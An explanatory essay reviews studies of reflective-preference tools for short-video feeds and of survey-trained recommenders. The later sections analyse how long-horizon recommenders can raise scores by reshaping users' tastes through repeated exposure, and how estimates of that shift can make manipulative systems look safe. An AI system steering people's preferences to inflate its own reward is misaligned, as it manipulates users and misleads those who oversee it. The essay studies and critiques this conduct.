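Compass, a browser extension Barua and colleagues built for YouTube Shorts, runs this cycle while people scroll. It prompts them to say what they want to see more of or avoid, changes the feed to match, and then prompts them again about the changed feed.

### An earlier test of ideal preferences

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues had already tested whether people benefit from recommendations based on what they would ideally want. First, 898 people rated news articles on a 100-point scale for how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used these ratings to train models that predict both kinds of preference.

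In the main experiment, 6,488 new people looked at posts about 42 articles and said how likely they would be to read each one now or save it for later. The system then recommended one of ten other articles. Some people got the article they were predicted to actually want most, others got the one they were predicted to ideally want most, and the rest got a random one. Everyone read the recommended article, even those who said they would rather not. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions picked different articles.

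| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Nobody in the main experiment had to say what they ideally wanted, so people weren't rating the article highly just to be consistent with an earlier answer. But people may use the same standard to judge what they "ideally" want and what leaves them "better off". The ideal system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a paternity scandal, and someone who thinks she ought to read about money may favour the tips in answering both questions, whether or not they help her.

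The comparison may also understate how much enjoyment people lose with ideal recommendations. In the training data, the ideal recommendation beat the actual one by about 15 points on ideal preference, but the actual recommendation beat the ideal one by only 4 points on actual preference. A platform that predicted actual preferences better might find a larger loss. And since each person received only one article, the experiment can't show whether a month of such recommendations would change what people ideally want.

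### From a liked video to a changed feed

Khambatta's group predicted people's ideals from other people's answers. Compass users write their own preferences or accept suggested ones, and can revise them at any time. Suppose the woman from the train installs Compass on her computer, since it doesn't run on phones. She still wants clips of her old club and little other football.

1. She likes a clip of her club. A language model turns the video into a topic of two or three words, which its instructions say should be slightly broader than the video itself. Compass offers her "Football Highlights" as something to see more of.
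2. She accepts, and the model writes up to five bullet points describing what the preference covers. This list is the rubric.
3. Compass calculates how similar each upcoming video is to the preference. When a video is close to the cut-off, a prompt asks whether she wants more like it.
4. Her answer turns that video into an example, and the model revises the rubric to fit. It can change the bullet points it wrote, but not any that she wrote.
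5. If fewer than 6% of her videos over 48 hours match the preference, Compass searches for matching ones, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend more. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos into her feed itself.

If a user dislikes a video, Compass suggests a topic to avoid and removes matching videos before she sees them. It also occasionally shows her a summary of what she has been watching and how her preferences have affected the feed.

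Compass's simulated viewing adds views and likes to the user's YouTube account that she didn't make herself, so anyone who tried to infer her revealed preferences from the account would partly be measuring Compass's activity.

### Ten days with 15 people

Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven, assigning them alternately rather than at random. They recruited the participants, nearly all aged 18 to 24, through personal connections and word of mouth. Over 10 days, participants used YouTube Shorts for up to five half-hour sessions. The simpler version showed no prompts in the feed. People could write preferences on a separate page, and the software then steered the feed once. To steer it again, they had to press a button.

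| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences created | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Refinements to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Wanted content, as a share of videos watched | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Wanted content, as a share of watch time | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The 29-percentage-point gap in wanted videos has a margin of error of about 19 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

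The difference in refinements is striking, but a refinement needn't involve much reflection. Of the 92 that Compass users made, 76 marked a video as a good or bad example, and only 10 changed the wording of a preference. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds (5.28 compared with 4.19). They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but those differences could be due to chance. The best evidence that they reflected more comes from interviews, where they described being more mindful of what they watched, while one person with the simpler version forgot it existed.

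The simpler version lacked both the prompts and the continuous steering, so the study can't separate their effects. The timing suggests that steering accounted for most of the difference between the two groups' feeds. Compass users' feeds matched their preferences well from the beginning and didn't improve over the sessions, though people kept refining what they wanted. Feeds in the simpler version improved by about 6 percentage points per session but never matched users' preferences as well as Compass feeds did. A third group with continuous steering but no prompts would show what the prompts add.

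### How the study decided what people wanted

The researchers used a classifier to decide whether participants wanted each video, rather than asking them. It counted a video as wanted if the video's description matched at least one of the person's "see more" preferences that was active at the end of the session. The researchers used the same classifier for both groups and left out the example videos, which only Compass users could add, so most of the 92 refinements couldn't change what counted as wanted.

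A new preference could, however. Suppose the woman watches 40 videos in a session, and eight match the preferences she had when she started. That makes 20% wanted. Another six are cooking clips. Near the end she likes one of them and accepts a suggestion to see more cooking. The study would now count all six as wanted, which raises the share to

(8 + 6) / 40 = 35%.

The feed is the same as before, and her tastes may be too, but the definition of wanted content has moved towards what the feed had already shown her.

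This probably explains only part of the 29-point gap. Of the 80 preferences Compass users created, 18 came from suggestions that followed a like or dislike, and people with the simpler version could also write new preferences halfway through a session. Compass did far more simulated viewing and inserted 107 videos directly, which must have increased the number of matches. The researchers could measure the effect of the changing definition by scoring each session against the preferences people had at its start.

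A match also doesn't mean that someone enjoyed the video. A tedious clip about the woman's old club would still be relevant to her preference. After the study, participants labelled 708 pairs of preferences and videos as relevant or irrelevant, and the researchers tested the classifier on 408 of them. About 79% of its matches were correct, and it found 59% of the relevant videos. Compass chooses videos by a very similar method, so a high score mainly shows that Compass delivered the topics people had named.

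Watch time offers a more independent check, although it is the measure that reflective preferences are supposed to improve on. The averages imply that Compass users spent roughly one and a half times as long on a matching video as on one that didn't match, while the other group spent about the same time on both. This suggests that the matching videos held people's interest, but they may also have been longer, or people may have paused to read the prompts on them.

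A larger experiment shows that asking people about their preferences can shift the standard they judge by. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. Half, chosen at random, then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone. The rest wrote a second description using written guidance on similar points. Everyone then rated 20 posts from a feed based on their first description and 20 from a feed based on the second.

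Among people who had the interview, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% the original. Among those who got written guidance, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the original. But the interviewed people gave lower ratings to posts in their original feeds than the guidance group did. Both groups had written their first descriptions before they were randomly assigned, so the original feeds should have been equally good on average.

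Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more demanding. Seeing better posts alongside the original ones may also have made the originals look worse. Either way, people's ratings of the same kind of feed fell within a single sitting of about 40 minutes. A study that asked Compass users to rate every video could have the same problem, because the prompts might raise users' standards so that a better feed scored no higher than before.

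### Where past viewing gets in

Compass can pass on the influence of earlier viewing at all three entry points. Its suggestions are part of how it elicits preferences, and most of them start from a video the feed has just shown. People were selective, accepting 18 of 67 suggestions and closing or swiping past the rest, but they could only accept what Compass offered. Compass is also instructed to suggest something slightly broader, which can turn a wish to see one football club into a wish to see football in general.

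People don't need a suggestion to be influenced this way. Participants in both groups tended to write preferences in response to whatever had appeared in their feeds, such as "Malcolm in the Middle", or to events in their lives. Compass can also suggest topics different from those in the feed, though it bases them on the person's existing interests and recent viewing. One participant, whose feed was mostly classic rock and guitar, asked for electronic music production and began to see it. Compass can therefore help people find content outside their usual feed, at least if they already know what else they would like.

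The rubric is also part of the elicitation. The feed determines which videos can become examples, and a language model infers what they have in common. In the researchers' tests, expanding a preference's title into bullet points made matching less accurate, especially for broad titles such as "lifestyle", because the bullet points covered things the person didn't care about. Barua and colleagues kept them because they give people something concrete to inspect and edit. But participants changed the bullet points only eight times (five deletions, two additions and one rewrite), so most of the wording that defined their preferences came from the model.

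Summaries affect what people believe about their own viewing. Compass groups recent videos by subject and gives each group a short label. Someone who sees that she has watched a lot of astronomy may well ask whether she wants more of it. She is less likely to ask whether she wants to be watching at one in the morning, because the summary has no label for that. Participants mostly wrote preferences about topics and seldom about variety, pace or compulsive use. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that prompts in a feed steer people towards reflecting on what is on the screen. An experiment on web search, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), suggests that AI summaries can also change what people think of the subject being summarised.

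Once the woman accepts "Football Highlights", Compass tries to keep football above 6% of her feed. She may have accepted without caring much, but after a few weeks of extra clips she may like football more and confirm the preference when Compass prompts her. The suggestion would then look like a good guess about her taste, even though it had helped create that taste.

### Ten coins for an ideal feed

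Researchers can give everyone the same options instead of drawing them from each person's own feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) did this with young American adults. Participants first spent one minute with a mock feed of eight news posts, reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided 10 coins among them according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed.

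People use the coins to indicate what share of the feed something should have, whereas a "see more" button only lets them request more of it than they get now. They also have to give up some of one thing to get more of another. But the researchers choose the options, so someone who would rather have no news at all can't use the coins to say so.

The 20 people in the analysis engaged about as much with low-quality sources as with high-quality ones, but gave significantly more coins to the high-quality ones. The selection of participants helped produce this gap, because the researchers wanted to interview people whose behaviour and answers conflicted. They kept only those who had engaged with a low-quality kind of post and given that kind one coin or none, and excluded four people who showed no such conflict.

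One coin is also weak evidence that someone wants to avoid something. A person who spread 10 coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them one coin each, so she could easily qualify as having a gap without preferring any source to another.

As a check, Kim and colleagues compared the coins with feeds that the same people later put together for a fictional user. The coins matched these feeds better than they matched a feed ranked by engagement. This suggests people answered consistently, but both tasks invited careful thought about what a feed should contain, and the same influences could have shaped both answers.

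The feed-building task also shows how missing knowledge limits reflection. Two participants wanted to build trustworthy, educational feeds but didn't know which news outlets were reliable. They ended up with feeds much like the engagement-ranked one, full of controversial and attention-grabbing posts. A prompt to think harder about their values wouldn't have helped, because they lacked information about the sources.

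### Support or steering

Barua and colleagues would probably accept that Compass influences what people say they want. In their view, reflective preferences aren't ready-made, and people need support to form them because fast-moving videos leave few moments for reflection. Popowski and colleagues go further, writing that suggestions "actively shape preference formation". Their participants often repeated the interviewer's examples, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Popowski and colleagues recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people revise their answers.

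This is a good reply to anyone who expects a neutral way of asking. Even an empty text box isn't neutral, because people fill it with whatever comes to mind, and much of that comes from their feeds. Giving reasons can also change a preference, even without software. But if all preferences need support to form, it matters more whether a particular prompt helped someone work out what she wanted or supplied the answer.

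The field study can't settle this. The share of prompts that Compass users rejected fell by about 3 percentage points per session. Barua and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts were getting more accurate, but users may also have got used to Compass's idea of their interests or stopped bothering to correct it. The share of prompts they confirmed hardly changed, which fits these explanations at least as well as it fits greater accuracy.

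Compass could test this by mixing suggestions based on a person's own viewing with some based on a stranger's, which the person ought to reject. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which students received eight AI suggestions for improving their writing, four sound and four deliberately flawed, and decided which to adopt. If people accepted both kinds of Compass suggestion equally often, their stated preferences would come mostly from the suggestions. If they turned down most of the stranger's, they would be judging the suggestions against preferences of their own.

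Researchers could also randomise the videos they ask people about. People who evaluate the output of AI systems often change their criteria as they see more of it, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of this change is genuine and how much is just a response to the particular outputs people see. To separate the two in a feed, researchers could take people who began with the same preference and ask them about different random sets of videos. If the videos help people work out what they want, their rubrics should grow more alike as they answer more questions. If the preference comes from the videos themselves, the rubrics should stay as different as the sets.

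A third test would be to switch off the prompts and the steering for several weeks, then let people choose between two unlabelled feeds, one based on their preferences before using Compass and the other on their preferences afterwards. If they chose the earlier feed, their new preferences had depended on the prompts or on recent viewing. If they chose the later one, Compass may have helped them discover something they like, but a taste that came from weeks of extra exposure could last just as long. The researchers could separate these two explanations only if they had chosen at random which topics Compass promoted.

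## When a recommender is trained to raise survey scores

Compass changes a feed in response to preferences that people write or approve. Many large platforms instead rank partly by predicted survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system on Facebook's short-video feed. Every day the app asks a random sample of users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. In tests with more than 10 million users, ranking partly by predicted answers raised high ratings by 5.4% and cut low ratings by 6.84%.

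Scores like these can rise because the system finds videos people already like, or because the videos change what people like, what they expect or how they answer. Meta's figures don't separate these explanations, since the groups were watching different feeds when they answered.

Exposure that changes people's answers is a source of error in a one-off survey. But if a company trains a recommender to raise survey scores, training reinforces whatever raises them, whether that is showing better videos or changing the viewer. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the system has no concept of taste.

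### One showing or twenty

Write *q*(*v*, *s*) for the score a person gives to video *v* when she is in state *s*. Her state includes her taste, beliefs and standards. A system with a short-horizon objective picks the video that will score highest now:

choose *v* to maximise *q*(*v*, *s*).

A system with a long-horizon objective picks a whole sequence of *T* videos:

choose *v*₁, …, *v*ₜ to maximise *q*(*v*₁, *s*₁) + *q*(*v*₂, *s*₂) + … + *q*(*v*ₜ, *s*ₜ), with *t* = *T*.

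Each video can change her state, so *s*₂ depends partly on *v*₁. A long-horizon system may therefore do best by showing a video she doesn't much like, because of its effect on her later answers.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Its only real number comes from an advertising experiment cited in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022). The experiment used pictures of made-up products, and each extra exposure to a product shape raised its rating by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale.

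Suppose a feed has two types of video. A woman initially rates type A at 4.5, and her rating can't rise above 5.0. She initially rates type B at 4.0, but that rating can rise to 6.5. Each time she sees a video, her rating of that type rises by 0.2 until it reaches its limit, and her rating of the other type doesn't change.

| Showing | Rating if always A | Total for A | Rating if always B | Total for B |
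|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 24.1 | 4.8 | 22.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 49.1 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| 11 | 5.0 | 54.1 | 6.0 | 55.0 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 99.1 | 6.5 | 113.1 |

A short-horizon system always shows A, because A scores higher at every step. A system that plans for 20 showings always shows B, which overtakes A at the eleventh showing. It can learn to do this just from records of other people who saw a lot of B and ended up giving it high scores, without a theory of mere exposure.

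If someone then asks the woman which type she prefers, she will say B after 20 showings of B (6.5 compared with 4.5) and A after 20 showings of A (5.0 compared with 4.0). In either case, her answer could be cited as evidence that the system had correctly identified her preference. But the short-horizon system has changed her too, doubling her preference for A from half a point to a full point. And because it never shows B, it collects no data on how much she could have liked B.

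The long-horizon feed may well be better for her. B could be chamber music, and the extra 14 points could be real enjoyment. But the totals would be the same if B were gossip she would rather not have got into.

The recommender's choice also depends on the size of the effect. In the advertising experiment, ratings rose by only 0.03 points per exposure when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. At that rate, B wouldn't overtake A until the 63rd showing. Sixty-three showings isn't many for a heavy user of a short-video app, but a system that planned only 20 showings ahead would keep showing A.

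If the app asks the woman to consider her goals before she rates each type, but her ratings still start at the same values and rise by 0.2 points per showing, every number in the table stays the same. Reflection helps only if it makes her ratings rise less with each showing. If it halved the rise to 0.1 points, as deliberation may have halved the effect of repeated fake news, B would overtake A at the 20th showing instead of the 11th. A system with a long enough horizon would still choose B.

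### Three models of changing taste

Real tastes don't rise in equal steps to a known maximum. Curmei and colleagues wrote three other rules for how tastes change, each based on an effect from psychology, and simulated how people who followed them would respond to different recommenders. They describe a video by a list of numbers, *v*, which might represent how much sport or comedy it contains, and a person's taste by a matching list, *p*. To get the person's rating of the video, they multiply each number in *v* by the matching number in *p*, add up the results, and add some noise.

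For mere exposure, the rule is

change in *p* = *g*(*v* − *p*).

If *g* is 0.1, each showing moves her taste a tenth of the remaining distance towards the video, even if she dislikes it, and seven showings close about half the gap. The rule leaves out the fact that people in experiments often like something less after many exposures. When the simulated recommender always chose the video with the highest predicted rating, people's tastes converged on a single video.

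The second rule represents operant conditioning, in which rewards make behaviour more likely and punishments make it less likely. Taste moves towards a video that is better than expected and away from one that is worse:

surprise = arctan(rating − expected rating)

change in *p* = *g* × |surprise| × (±*v* − *p*).

The sign is plus for a pleasant surprise and minus for a disappointment. The expected rating is an average of past ratings that gives recent ones more weight. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which contradicts its own description.)

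This rule makes taste rise and fall in cycles. A person enjoys a type of video, gets more of it and likes it even more, until her expectations catch up. Then a slight disappointment lowers her rating, which leads to further disappointments, and she loses interest until something else surprises her. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature, so the rule may be wrong. They also acknowledge that applying operant conditioning, a theory of behaviour, to preferences is a stretch.

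The third effect, hedonic adaptation, is the tendency for happiness to return to its usual level after a change. Here taste drifts back to a fixed baseline, *b*, whatever the feed shows:

change in *p* = *g*(*b* − *p*).

Adaptation can limit mere exposure without cancelling it. Suppose the feed keeps showing one video, and each showing closes 10% of the gap between her taste and the video while adaptation closes 1% of the gap back to her baseline. Her taste settles where the two pulls are equal:

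0.1(*v* − *p*) = 0.01(*p* − *b*).

That point is ten-elevenths of the way from her baseline to the video. If the showings stopped, her taste would slowly return to where it began.

How much a long-horizon system gains by changing people's preferences depends on which rule is closest to the truth. Under mere exposure, the gain can last as long as the system keeps showing the items, while under operant conditioning, rising expectations reduce it. Curmei and colleagues did not test any of the rules on data from a real recommender.

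They also simulated a recommender that favours videos in whichever direction a person's taste has just moved. For people with fixed tastes, it gave a worse combination of engagement and variety than a standard method. For people who followed the mere-exposure rule, it did better on both, because it kept changing their tastes, which let it show them many different things they liked. A company that tracked only engagement and variety would see the improvement but not that it came from changing people's tastes.

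Later models give people some ability to resist. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a person's opinion is a weighted mix of her original opinion and what the system recommends, and she can click less to limit the system's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of other people, and in its model recommendations directly change the opinions only of those who click. Clicking less would protect someone whose taste changes when she chooses to watch something, but it wouldn't help much against mere exposure, which can change how much people like pictures they hardly notice.

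### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Before releasing a new recommender, a platform could try to estimate how the system would change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a four-step method for this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

1. Collect records of what existing recommenders offered people and what they chose.
2. Train a model on these records to infer people's preferences and predict how they will change. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
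3. Use the model to simulate people's choices and preferences under the new recommender.
4. Run the same simulation with a reference policy, meaning a recommender whose effects on people the designers are willing to accept, and compare the results.

The comparison tests whether the items people choose under the new recommender would also have appealed to them if they had spent the same time with the reference policy. If not, the new recommender has probably changed them a lot.

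The researchers then built this comparison into training. Instead of maximising engagement alone, the system maximises the sum of three values for the items people choose:

value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by preferences under the reference policy.

The experiment used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users were more predictable near two points on the circle, and predictable users engaged more, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those points. The baseline was a recommender that showed items at random. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories.

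| Preferences used to value the items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but the value of what people chose was slightly below zero when measured by their initial preferences. The short-horizon system pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly.

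The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum, so the sum's rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks. The fall in engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 is more informative. It is a loss of about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would accept willingly.

These results also assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. The researchers repeated the training with a model that had learned these changes from users' choices alone. The penalised system still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model estimated the first figure well, at 15.15, but put the second at 7.17, more than twice the true value. It ranked the systems correctly but made the one that shifted users most look much safer than it was. A platform that used such estimates to decide whether a system was safe enough to release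 could easily approve an unsafe one.

Nobody can check the method against real people's preferences in the same way, because a platform never observes those preferences directly. Curmei and colleagues add that the paper doesn't establish whether its model of preference change applies to recommender systems. In that model, which comes from economics, people adopt preferences that will be easier for the feed to satisfy.

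### Choosing the reference policy

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare the preferences people develop under a recommender with those they would develop if they could see everything available and choose freely. Since nobody can observe the latter, they use random recommendations as a stand-in. But a random feed reflects whatever people upload. If half the videos on a platform are celebrity gossip, about half the random feed will be too, and the resulting taste for gossip will count as natural under this method.

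The choice of reference can reverse the result. In the example with types A and B, one reference is no feed, which leaves the woman's ratings at 4.5 for A and 4.0 for B. Another is a feed that alternates between A and B. After 20 videos from that feed, she would rate A at 5.0 and B at 6.0. The table applies the three-part sum to both cases.

| Ratings used to value 20 showings | Always A | Always B |
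|---|---|---|
| Current | 99.1 | 113.1 |
| Initial | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| With no feed | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| With an alternating feed | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Sum, with no feed as the reference | 279.1 | 273.1 |
| Sum, with the alternating feed as the reference | 287.8 | 291.1 |

If the reference is no feed, the penalty is strong enough to make the system choose A. If the reference is the alternating feed, the system chooses B despite the penalty, because the woman would have come to like B anyway. Both references seem reasonable, and her answers don't show which one to use.

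*Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 proposal to limit how far a system may shift people's preferences, leaves open what that shift should be measured against. It suggests a baseline of minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. It also warns that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction, because helping her would count as influence.

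Another weakness of its formula is that it compares only a person's average expected preferences under the two policies. A feed that was equally likely to push her towards either of two opposite views could leave that average unchanged, and the formula would then register no influence. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would avoid this. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper does not test it in an experiment or a simulation.

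### Which version of a person should count

A designer also has to decide whose judgment to use when a person's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight answers. The last column of this table applies each one to the woman's choice between A and B. It uses having no feed as the reference and gives watching nothing a value of zero.

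| Objective | How it values what she watches | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By her ratings at each moment, added up | B |
| Final | By her ratings at the end | B |
| Initial | By her ratings at the start | A |
| Natural shift | By the ratings she would have had without the system | A |
| Constrained real-time | By her current ratings, but the system may not change how they develop | Nothing |
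| Myopic | By her current ratings, one showing at a time | A |
| Privileged | By the ratings that the designer considers correct | Up to the designer |
| Unambiguous benefit | Must be at least as good as no system by every set of ratings she could come to hold | A or B |

Judging by final preferences gives a system the most freedom to change people, because it ignores any objections they had at the start. In the example, always showing B would score 20 × 6.5 = 130 by this standard, and always showing A would score 20 × 5.0 = 100. Judging by initial preferences avoids this but can lock people into their earlier preferences. If a friend got the woman interested in B, the system would keep showing her A.

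The initial objective can even give a system an incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate it once he became one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into a life he no longer wanted.

The more cautious objectives often allow a system to do very little. If every showing changes her ratings, the constrained objective permits no showings. The unambiguous-benefit rule is easy to satisfy here because she never gives a rating below zero. But suppose a man hates conspiracy videos at first and would come to love them after seeing them. Showing them would fail the rule when judged by his initial preferences, and in the paper's version of this case the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

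*Constructive Alignment* requires that people endorse what happened to them when they look back from the end of the period. This requirement is close to the final objective. The woman would probably endorse 20 showings of either type, because she would prefer whichever one she had seen. The limit on influence would then be the only constraint, and it depends on the choice of reference.

Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the horizon works only in some cases. It rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the reward for slower influence, as with B during the first ten showings. But a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait if clickbait gets the highest response now, while one that looks further ahead can take into account the loss of trust that follows.

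They also prove that, in a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and no way back to the first, a real-time system that plans far enough ahead will change a person whenever doing so raises her long-run average score. The same reasoning applies in the example, where B eventually earns 1.5 points more per showing than A, which over a long enough period outweighs any fixed loss of points. These mathematical results describe what the best-performing system would do, so they don't show how often real recommenders find such strategies.

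### Surveys and feedback loops on live platforms

Most of the survey-trained systems that companies have described look only one step ahead. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Kuaishou, which asks people during a video, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it click on it, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. The model updates as answers arrive. In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.5% to 0.9% and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% to 1.1%.

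Li and colleagues deliberately measure people's immediate experience rather than their long-term interests or values, so the system gets no direct reward for changing people's tastes over many videos. But because it keeps learning from new answers, it can still reinforce whatever people have come to like, as the short-horizon system did with A. The researchers didn't test whether the week changed people's preferences.

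A company can also choose its survey question with a longer-term goal in mind. Meta researchers asked people in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just been shown. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), named after this measure, reports that the answers predicted next-day returns better than clicks, likes, or answers about whether a video was worth people's time. Ranking partly by predicted answers increased both retention and engagement in a 14-day test.

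This question asks people to predict their behaviour, not to say whether they approve of it. Someone who wishes she could stop watching gossip may honestly answer "very likely". Selecting a question because it predicts retention therefore brings back much of the problem surveys were supposed to correct. The answers correlate with judgments of whether a video was worth people's time (0.63), but the two can still differ considerably.

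The clearest field evidence of a lasting feedback loop comes from an experiment that measured behaviour rather than survey answers. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, the platform promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to sleep. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18% compared with the control group. The increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended.

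Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. The campaign revealed this demand, and the recommender learned from their responses and kept showing them related videos. On this account, people already had the taste, and only the system's estimate of it changed.

People may also have come to like celebrity videos because the campaign showed them more of them, and the recommender would have responded in the same way. The researchers found that the pattern of effects across users and types of content fitted discovery, but in the weeks after the campaign the two groups differed in both their current feeds and their past exposure. The platform could separate the explanations by giving some users from both groups a version of the recommender frozen before the campaign. If the people who had seen the sleep reminders still watched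 more celebrity videos than the others, the campaign had probably changed their taste. If the difference disappeared, the updated recommender had been maintaining it.
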